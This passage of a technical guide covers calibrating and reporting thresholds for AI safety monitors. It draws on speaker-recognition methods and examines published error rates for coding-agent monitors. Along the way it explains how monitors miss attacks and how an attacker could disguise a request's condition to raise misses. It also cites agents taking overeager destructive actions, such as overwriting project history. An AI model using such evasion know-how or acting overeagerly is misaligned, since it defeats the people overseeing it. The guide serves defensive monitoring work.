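Calibration nearly halved the actual cost of the better detector, SSL-MHFA, on the evaluation data, but the cost was still almost five times as high as on the development data. Some of that difference arose because the detector separated real and fake speech less well, with an equal error rate of 8.1% on the evaluation data, compared with 1.2% on the development data. Zhang and colleagues don't report a minimum cost, so it is impossible to tell how much a better threshold would have lowered the actual cost. The development cost is also optimistic because the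 calibration's scale and shift were fitted to the same recordings.

### Comparing each score with a reference set

Score normalisation tries to cancel a shift without any labelled data from the new condition. A speaker recognition system compares two recordings. To normalise the result, it also compares each of them with a reference set of other people's recordings, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each:

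normalised score = ½ × [(*s* − μ₁)/σ₁ + (*s* − μ₂)/σ₂].

Suppose a noisy telephone line raises all of the first recording's scores by one point. The mean of those scores, μ₁, also rises by one point, so the first term stays the same. The second term rises because μ₂ has not changed. Normalisation therefore removes only about half of the shift if the two standard deviations are similar. Adaptive versions use only the highest-scoring reference recordings.

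In *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems*, Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2022) tested this with a reference set of 7,376 recordings in several languages. They also tested SONet, which uses two neural networks to predict a separate scale and shift for each pair of recordings. They did the final calibration of every system on NIST's 2018 development data, which matched only the 2019 test. Each cell gives the minimum cost, then the actual cost, at a β of 19.

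| Method | NIST 2019, matched | NIST 2016, other languages | VOiCES, other channel | Private calls, other language and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale and shift | 0.162, 0.185 | 0.408, 0.577 | 0.219, 0.540 | 0.604, 0.975 |
| The same, with normalisation | 0.169, 0.195 | 0.256, 0.257 | 0.229, 0.245 | 0.609, 0.737 |
| SONet | 0.165, 0.168 | 0.399, 2.042 | 0.196, 0.261 | 0.609, 0.746 |
| SONet with duration, normalisation and a penalty | 0.169, 0.182 | 0.256, 0.257 | 0.230, 0.234 | 0.609, 0.767 |

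Normalisation cut the calibration loss on VOiCES from 0.321 to 0.016 and raised the minimum cost only slightly. On the matched test, it made results slightly worse.

SONet shows the trade-off that Lavrentyeva and colleagues found when they had no data from the test condition. It separated speakers best on VOiCES, with an equal error rate of 4.5% compared with 5.9% for a single scale and shift. But on the 2016 test its actual cost was 2.042, about twice the cost of never raising an alarm. Training can lower SONet's error either by correcting the calibration or by separating speakers better, and its scale and shift depended partly on who was speaking. The version in the last row has a penalty that discourages this dependence. Its actual cost on the 2016 test was only 0.257, but its equal error rate on VOiCES rose to 6.3%.

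Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer found normalisation less reliable. It helped on recordings similar to the training data but did not give well-calibrated scores in unseen conditions. They took their reference set from the training data, which may explain part of the difference, but the systems and tests also differed.

A monitor scores one case at a time, so it has no pairs to compare. The nearest equivalent would be to find harmless cases that resemble the new one, subtract their mean score from its score, and divide by their standard deviation. These cases would have to resemble it in length, language or format rather than content, because matching on content might cancel out the features that make an attack suspicious. Published tests of this method on language-model monitors are hard to find. The jailbreak detector MTK also compares prompts with a reference set, and its results varied greatly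 with the choice of reference prompts, so an operator should test several sets.

### Letting the scale and shift depend on the input

Condition-aware calibration replaces the fixed scale and shift with functions:

ℓ = *a*(*z*) × *s* + *b*(*z*),

where *z* is a short list of numbers that describes the conditions of the recordings. In Ferrer and McLaren (2019), in *A Discriminative Condition-Aware Backend for Speaker Verification*, a separate network produced *z* after training on labelled conditions such as language, channel and type of noise. The need for this was clear from their tests of ordinary calibration, in which none of three calibration sets was best for every test. Merging the sets gave a compromise that depended heavily on how much of each went in.

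Ferrer and McLaren (2020), in *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions*, removed the need for labels by training the part that produces *z* together with the rest of the system. The 2021 version added a separate adjustment for the length of the recordings. Its actual Cllr was lower than that of the two main baselines on every evaluation set, and up to 85% lower than the standard system's. On one large set, the part that uses *z* reduced Cllr from 0.11 to 0.08. Unlike the standard system, the 2021 version always had a better actual Cllr than a system with no information, but in some conditions its actual Cllr remained well above the minimum.

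The extra computation is modest. The 2021 system has 31% more parameters than the standard one and takes 2.4 times as long to score, but it still scores 24 million pairs in 2.9 seconds. Development is harder because adding the adjustable scale and shift to an existing scoring model gave no consistent improvement, so the team had to train the whole scoring stage together. Monitors would probably present the same difficulty, and their developers might have to retrain the probe.

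In unseen conditions, actual Cllr also rose and fell sharply from one small training update to the next, while minimum Cllr hardly changed, because each update shifted or stretched all the scores in a condition together. A developer who watched only AUROC would have missed these changes. Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer therefore tested every update in the later stages of training on a mixture of familiar and unseen conditions and kept the best version. Versions chosen on familiar conditions alone did extremely badly on unseen ones. Moving the unseen sets into the training data made the final results worse, so those sets were more useful for choosing a version than for training it.

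The method can still fail on a new combination of familiar features. In the 2020 study, it was badly calibrated on studio-quality recordings of Chinese speakers. The training data included Chinese telephone calls and clean recordings of Australian English, but no clean recordings of Chinese. Ordinary calibration fitted to the Australian recordings did better.

For a monitor, *z* could describe the prompt's length and language, the number of turns and the tools available. The closest work on language models concerns sets of plausible answers rather than alarms. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers a model whose configuration may change without the user's knowledge. One method protects against such changes with a single cautious threshold. Another calculates a threshold for each configuration, then uses the model's output probabilities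 to infer which configurations are plausible. The paper treats the second method as a stricter baseline, not as one that is always better.

A monitor could use the same idea when two conditions are plausible for a session. The higher of their thresholds would keep false alarms within the budget, while the lower would preserve detection, so the operator would still have to decide which matters more.

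### Finding matching data for each case, or declining to decide

Trial-based calibration fits a new scale and shift for every case. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, do this in four steps:

1. A similarity model, trained to recognise whether two recordings come from the same condition regardless of who is speaking, compares the new recordings with a large labelled collection.
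2. The system selects the most similar recordings and pairs them up, aiming for about 100 pairs from the same speaker.
3. If it finds fewer than 20 such pairs that are similar enough, it gives no calibrated score.
4. Otherwise it fits a scale and shift to the selected pairs, with a penalty for straying far from the values for the whole collection.

The penalty makes the fit more stable when there are few matching pairs. The team compared each method's Cllr with the value from ordinary calibration on matched data. Cllr was 32% higher on average with one scale and shift for everything, but at most 2% higher with trial-based calibration when the collection contained matching data. The trial-based system declined 16% of cases when matching data was available and 82% after the team removed it.

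The team also tested a stronger system on a separate set of FBI recordings, calibrating it on data from other sources and not letting it decline. Average Cllr fell from 0.38 to 0.28. Calibration on matched data gave 0.17, so the method closed about half of the gap.

Declining failed on very clean interviews, where it was needed most. With matching data removed, the system declined only 13% of these cases, and Cllr on the rest was more than double its value with matching data. The similarity model had been trained mainly on degraded recordings, which may be why it failed to detect that clean ones were different. The method is also slow. In the 2020 comparison, it took about 3,000 minutes on a test that condition-aware calibration finished in under 10 seconds, and it produced worse scores.

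A monitor could similarly look up past sessions that resemble each new one. But the 20 same-speaker pairs correspond to 20 bad cases, and few operators have that many for each condition. An operator could instead apply the ranked-score rule to harmless sessions alone, which requires at least 59 that resemble the new one for a 5% budget. The similarity model would have to ignore harmfulness, just as the voice model ignores the speaker. This may be difficult because, in Fomin's probes, the information that identified a dataset overlapped with the information that identified an attack.

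It is unclear whether anyone has built such a monitor. *CorrectGuard* discusses withholding a guardrail's verdict based on how likely the verdict is to be right, not on whether matching data exist.

Letting a monitor decline cases it can't judge is most useful when another system can take over. A court can do without the evidence if a forensic expert refuses to compare two recordings, but an agent's command must be either allowed or blocked. If the operator allows every case the monitor can't judge, attackers will make their requests unusual. Blocking them all would shut out legitimate users with unusual work.

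### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

A cascade applies two thresholds to the scores of a monitor that uses little compute. Cases below the lower threshold pass, cases above the upper one raise an alarm, and a monitor that uses more compute classifies those in between. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions. The weighted test error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. The cascade had a lower error than either while sending about 8% of cases to Flash.

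The team also reports that a cascade can be more accurate than Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. If every case cost the same, that budget would pay for sending only about 2% of cases to Flash, so the accuracy and cost results may come from different settings. The saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars overlap and the team used the test results to choose how many cases to send to Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error, so the probe must have been right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

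*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, warns that badly calibrated scores can undermine a cascade without anyone noticing. In the running example, suppose an operator tunes a cascade on condition A and sends scores between 2 and 4 to the stronger model, which then receives about 2.3% of harmless cases. When traffic from condition B arrives, that share rises to 16%, but only 0.13% of harmless cases raise an alarm directly. The shift mostly causes extra computation, which the operator will notice.

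If the operator instead tunes the cascade on B, with thresholds of 3 and 5, half of all bad cases in traffic from A score below 3 and never reach the stronger model. The Gemini attention probe, which missed most long attacks, would have caused this problem if those attacks had scored below the lower threshold. A cascade therefore protects better against scores that rise than against scores that fall.

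### Adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs could catch some of the cases that a cascade lets through. It measures how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not the conversation looks harmful. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested such detectors on a benchmark called MOOD in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026). Commercial guard models may already have seen most known kinds of failure, so the team trained its own on a restricted dataset. It then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excluded, including jailbreaks, scheming, extreme flattery and lies about tool use.

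One detector uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text improbable. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. The team added the detector's score to the guard's:

combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score.

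It chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Every threshold gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar safe conversations. The table shows results for guards built on Gemma 2 9B. The average covers eight test sets, one for each of the seven new kinds of failure and one of familiar unsafe conversations.

| Monitor | Detection, average of eight unsafe test sets | Detection, jailbreaks | Detection, insecure code | False alarms, harmless Swahili |
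|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

On the seven new kinds of failure, average detection rose from 31.3% with the guard alone to 39.2% with both detectors added. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code. Adding a detector also helped more than using a larger model. The best monitor that combined a detector with a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without a detector. Training the guard on more varied failures improved its detection of some other kinds, but not reliably.

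As the last column shows, nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili raised an alarm when the monitor included Mahalanobis distance, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar traffic would have made the model useless to Swahili speakers. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average detection at 44.8%. This repair needs little data, but 7.6% is still far above 1%, and somebody first has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Harmful requests in Swahili would also look more familiar after the repair, so the guard would have to recognise them by their content.

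An operator could avoid many of these false alarms by sending unfamiliar cases to a stronger model instead of adding unfamiliarity to the suspicion score. Swahili speakers would then face a delay instead of a refusal, and an unfamiliar attack with a low suspicion score would still get a second check.

### One shared threshold or one per condition

Condition-aware calibration keeps a single threshold, log β, on the calibrated scores. On the raw scores, the threshold is (log β − *b*)/*a*, which changes with the input. When β is 99, the raw-score threshold is 3.03 in condition A and 4.03 in condition B, which is equivalent to using two separate thresholds. Under either description, the system has to know each case's condition.

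Mistakes about the condition can soon cancel the benefit. In the example, using the right threshold in each condition costs 0.63 on average, while swapping them costs 1.55. If the system misidentifies a share *e* of cases, regardless of their scores, the average cost is

0.63 + 0.92*e*.

The best shared threshold has a loss of 0.73, so separate thresholds are worse once the system misidentifies the condition in more than about 11% of cases. With separate thresholds, an attacker who can make a request from condition A pass for one from B without changing its score raises the chance of a miss from 51% to 85%.

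Separate thresholds also need more data. With 20 conditions and a 1% false-alarm budget, the ranked-score rule needs at least 299 harmless units per condition (5,980 in all) for 95% confidence in each threshold separately. For 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds meet the budget, it needs 597 per condition (11,940 in all). As a compromise, the penalty used in trial-based calibration keeps a condition with little data close to the shared scale and shift and lets one with plenty of data move further away, but it does not guarantee the false-alarm rate.

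An auditor can test a shared threshold by running the monitor on each condition. With separate thresholds, the auditor also has to check how the system assigns each case to a condition, and needs a record of the threshold it used. A threshold that changes continuously with the input is even harder to check because there is no list of thresholds.

Separate thresholds are easiest to justify for conditions the operator can observe directly, such as the product, the tool environment or the prompt length. There is some evidence from speaker recognition for starting with length. In the 2021 system, the adjustment for duration added only 20 parameters to a model with over 330,000, yet it produced the largest gain in most of the FBI conditions. Prompt length also caused some of the worst failures in the Gemini probes, and a monitor can measure it exactly. The operator would still need long harmless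 prompts to set a threshold that varies with length, and long attacks to test it. Such a threshold could not help if the probe's scores no longer separated harmless prompts from attacks.

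## Reporting the threshold and checking it in use

Other people, such as customers, auditors or the colleague who takes over the monitor, will have to decide whether to rely on it. They need to know the threshold, the evidence behind it and whether the published error rates still hold, because those rates apply to one threshold on one kind of traffic.

### What to report

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
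|---|---|
| Target behaviour, and what an alarm triggers | An alarm on a harmful request that the agent refused is correct or false depending on the target. |
| Share of traffic the monitor checks | The detection rate applies only to cases that reach the monitor. |
| Alarm unit | Nobody can compare a rate per action with a rate per session. |
| Threshold, monitor version and the rule that chose the threshold | Another person can repeat the choice and see whether it used test results. |
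| Source of the threshold-setting data and number of independent units | Readers can judge whether the traffic resembles their own and whether there was enough of it for the budget. |
| Realised false-alarm and detection rates in each condition, with counts and intervals | Either rate alone can look good for a useless monitor, and a rate from 20 cases may be luck. |
| Worst condition | Attackers will look for it, and an average can hide it. |
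| Actual and minimum cost, with the β used | The difference, the calibration loss, separates a badly placed threshold from weak scores. |
| AUROC in each condition | It helps developers choose a repair, but it can't replace the error rates. |

The jailbreak tests by Tehabsim and colleagues show why the worst condition needs its own row. They tested 16 combinations of internal detector and language model at a 5% false-alarm budget. In 11 of them, the detector caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family of 50 or more prompts, even though its AUROC for that family was at least 0.85.

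### Three proposals for reporting

One proposal, borrowed from research on privacy attacks, is that anyone who publishes a misalignment detector should report its detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and draw the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. False-alarm rates below 1% take up half the width of a logarithmic axis that runs from 0.01% to 100%, but only a hundredth of an ordinary axis. The three detection rates are easy to produce and to compare between papers, and they reveal weaknesses that a high AUROC hides, as in the sleeper-agent probe.

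However, all three thresholds come from the test data's own ROC curve, so the numbers only show performance with a perfectly placed threshold. The proposal also leaves out the alarm unit and the number of cases. 500 harmless cases, for example, are too few to measure detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate, because a single false alarm is 0.2%.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the source of the data used to set the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate on traffic like that in deployment, and the detection rate for each attack family. For detectors that compare prompts with reference data, they also recommend reporting results from several random draws of that data. Reporting these results would reveal a threshold that does not transfer, but the recommendations don't cover costs or the alarm unit.

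The most detailed proposal, Gao's "Operational Validity Contract", has eight fields. The table shows how he filled them in for his AgentDojo test.

| Field | Entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Observability: what a monitor without activations may read | The visible history up to the tool result with the instructions |
| Identity: what must not appear in both training and test data | The user's task, with the model and its settings fixed |
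| Timing | The agent's first request after that tool result |
| Unit | One security case, with ten attempts |
| Comparator | A monitor using the text, details of the tools and three forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The highest harmless score in each separate case, with the ranked-score rule |
| Cost | False alarms on safe attempts against detected unsafe ones; review and blocking costs not measured |

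Gao then limits developers to three levels of claim, each with more requirements than the last. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires a probe that ranks new cases well. "Restricted predictive value" also requires the probe to clearly outperform a monitor that sees only the visible information at the same moment. For "alarm-policy validity", the developer must also fix the threshold on independent data, meet the false-alarm budget and a minimum detection rate on the test, and have enough test cases to meet a standard set in advance.

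No monitor reached the top level in any of Gao's four settings. The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals reached the second level. Those for AgentDojo and browser agents stayed at the first level because adding activations did not clearly improve on the text-only monitor.

That requirement suits research on activations better than it suits an operator choosing an alarm. A probe that only matched a text monitor, using a hundredth of the compute, would stay at the lowest level however few errors it made. The contract also doesn't include the minimum cost, so it doesn't measure how much of a failure comes from the threshold. Gao reports results for groups of tasks but doesn't set a limit for each group, and lists drift and adaptive attacks as open problems.

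### The error rates of auto mode

Anthropic has published more about the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode than most developers publish about theirs. The table shows Anthropic's figures for the two-stage system, with 95% intervals added.

| Data | Cases | Error | First stage | Both stages | Interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
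| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases. Its 95% interval runs from 8.2% to 30.3%, so the true miss rate on such actions could be one in twelve or nearly one in three. There would be a 2.5% chance of nine or more misses if the true rate were 8.2%, and the same chance of nine or fewer if it were 30.3%.

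The 6.6% can't be a simple count of misses, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain the figure.

The figures do support adding the second stage. It raised the miss rate by about 10 percentage points and lowered the false-alarm rate by about 8, so it reduces the weighted cost whenever β is above about 1.3. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would be better only for an operator who considers a miss at least about 800 times as bad as a false alarm.

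The miss rate on new cases is probably higher than 17%, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 actions and used them to decide what the monitor should read. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it lacks any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

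The error rates also reflect use by Anthropic's employees under one version of the instructions. Customers can edit the lists of trusted services, forbidden actions and exceptions, and each edit may change both rates. Calls to read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the monitor, so it cannot catch harm done that way.

### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. At one point the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, and later gave the same commands to auto mode.

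| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that the monitor catches more of the obvious dangers than people who are clicking through requests. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor or the people. Auto mode's 11% miss rate does not show an improvement on the earlier 17%, because these commands were clearly dangerous, while the earlier misses mostly involved questions of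 consent.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't support that conclusion without a count of how many blocks were correct, because false alarms alone could produce it. If errors were independent and the false-alarm rate were 0.4% per call, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 checked calls would contain a false alarm.

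### Operating points published by OpenAI

OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. It reviews actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted part of the machine where it may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor approved 99.1% of a sample of such actions that users had approved. If the users were right, the false-alarm rate is 0.9%. Among all actions, including those inside the sandbox, the share blocked is only 0.07%. To compare either number with Anthropic's 0.4%, a reader would need to know which calls Anthropic counted.

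The catch rate also depends on which actions count as attacks. The monitor caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, mainly because the monitor rated the missed cases as not serious enough. Researchers often agreed with those ratings. The monitor caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The article doesn't give the sizes of these test sets, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

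OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports only recall for its misuse monitors. It acknowledges that the stronger cybersecurity safeguards can cause friction for harmless users but doesn't say how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the thresholds of the new misalignment monitor as "conservative" without giving a number. That word could describe a monitor that raises alarms readily or one that rarely interrupts.

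The Astra card does contain both error rates from an outside test of the model together with its biology safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that this system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's miss rate was thus 16.7 percentage points lower than Sol's and its false-alarm rate 3.7 points higher, which reduces the weighted cost only if β is below about 4.5. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, β is that low only if a miss is considered at least 220 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Many people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, and they can debate it because both rates are public.

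### A specimen report

Suppose a company has a monitor for agents that work with its data. A short report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Sending company data outside the company without permission |
| Response to an alarm | The agent pauses and a person reviews the action |
| Coverage | Every task in which the agent has network access |
| Alarm unit | One task, scored by its most suspicious step |
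| Threshold | 3.42 for monitor version 1.3, the fifth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores |
| Threshold-setting data | One task from each of 1,000 users, all under 100 steps |
| Requirements set in advance | At most 1% false alarms and at least 60% detection in every condition |
| Error weights | β = 10, for one bad task in 1,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm |

| Condition | False alarms (95% interval) | Detection (95% interval) | Actual cost | Minimum cost | AUROC |
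|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks under 100 steps | 10 of 2,000: 0.5% (0.2–0.9%) | 60 of 80: 75% (64–84%) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Tasks over 100 steps | 22 of 400: 5.5% (3.5–8.2%) | 28 of 30: 93% (78–99%) | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| New database tool (worst condition) | 0 of 500: 0% (0–0.7%) | 8 of 40: 20% (9–36%) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The company can use the monitor on familiar tasks under 100 steps, where both intervals lie within the requirements. On long tasks, the monitor raises too many false alarms, and the large calibration loss suggests that a separate threshold would solve most of the problem. With the new database tool, it misses most bad tasks and raises no false alarms. Even the best threshold there would leave a cost of 0.62, so the company needs another safeguard, such as human approval for every transfer, until it has improved the monitor.

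Pooling the three conditions would give a false-alarm rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of 64%. The monitor would then seem to exceed its false-alarm budget only slightly and to detect enough in every condition.

### Counting alarms in use

Once the monitor is running, the number of alarms is the easiest sign of a shift. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, 100,000 harmless tasks lead to 100 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of

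√(100,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 10.

A count of 150 is five standard deviations above the expected count. If alarms are independent, a count that high would occur by chance about twice in a million periods, so the operator should look for a change in the traffic, the model or the monitor.

A false-alarm budget of 0.1% does not mean that the rate is 0.1%, however. Suppose the operator set the threshold with the ranked-score rule and 10,000 harmless tasks. The rule selects the fifth-highest score, which leads to only 50 false alarms per 100,000 tasks on average. The true rate is also uncertain. To allow for this, Gao uses the beta-binomial distribution. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest of *m* harmless scores, the number of false alarms among *n* new harmless units follows

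BetaBinomial(*n*, *r*, *m* − *r* + 1).

Here the standard deviation is about 23, and the probability of a count of at least 150 is about 0.1%. That is still a clear warning, though much weaker than under the simple calculation. After a few stable months, the operator can use the measured rate as the baseline instead.

In practice, alarms also arrive in clusters. If each unusual project causes five alarms, the standard deviation around a mean of 100 rises from 10 to 22, and a count of 150 is no longer remarkable. Operators should also count the users or projects behind the alarms, and read a sample of the alarms, since a rise may come from more misuse rather than more false alarms.

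An operator with only 10,000 tasks expects ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, and would see 15 or more by chance about 8% of the time. Counting the tasks that score above a lower level can give an earlier warning that scores have shifted. If 5% of harmless tasks normally score above that level, about 5,000 of 100,000 tasks will do so, with a standard deviation of 69. A 5% rise in that count would add 250 tasks, more than three standard deviations, while a 5% rise in the 100 alarms expected from the same tasks would be too small to distinguish from chance. The operator still needs the alarm count, because the highest scores can shift while the rest stay the same.

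A sudden fall in false alarms deserves as much attention as a rise, because the monitor may also be missing more of what it should catch. This happened when the threshold from condition B was applied to traffic from condition A. Users will not complain about fewer false alarms, so the operator has to look for the fall.

Alarm counts can also reveal that a monitor is not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, working classifiers would have raised about 13,000 alarms. Counting alarms separately for each source of traffic would have shown zero for these platforms.

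### Looking for misses

The monitor raises no alarm when it misses a bad task, and reviewers rarely find misses by reading random unflagged tasks. If one task in 10,000 is bad and the monitor catches 75% of bad tasks, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 unflagged tasks on average to find one miss.

Operators can check the detection rate in use by planting cases they know are bad. If the expected rate is 75%, 100 planted cases should raise about 75 alarms, with a standard deviation of about four, so 60 alarms would suggest that the true rate is lower. The planted cases need to pass through every stage, including human review, because a later stage may dismiss a correct alarm. They also need to resemble current misuse, because a monitor may still catch older kinds of attack while missing new ones.

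Cases that people find independently, through user reports or investigations, are more realistic than planted ones. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were found this way, and OpenAI tests its misuse monitors partly on conversations from its investigations team. But people tend to notice obvious cases, so a monitor that catches everything they report may still miss subtler misuse. Planted and independently found cases complement each other, and the operator should report a separate detection rate for each.

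### When to test again

Some changes call for a new test even if the alarm count looks normal:

- A new version of the monitored model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activations differ.
- A new version of the monitor, including a change in how it combines scores.
- A changed prompt or setting. As Fomin found, new wording alone can transform both error rates.
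- A new product, tool or group of users. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the published tests cover only Claude Code.
- A new definition of misuse, or a harsher response to alarms, which may require a smaller false-alarm budget.
- A newly published attack, or an unexplained change in the number of alarms.

The operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, both harmless and bad, to see what changed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic had given the monitor more information about the code and data it protects, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared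 with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The results on held-out attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic only fixed the examples it was shown. But Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for the new version with these results, so part of the gain may come from blocking more calls of every kind, including harmless ones. Running both versions on a few thousand harmless calls would show whether the new one blocks more of them.
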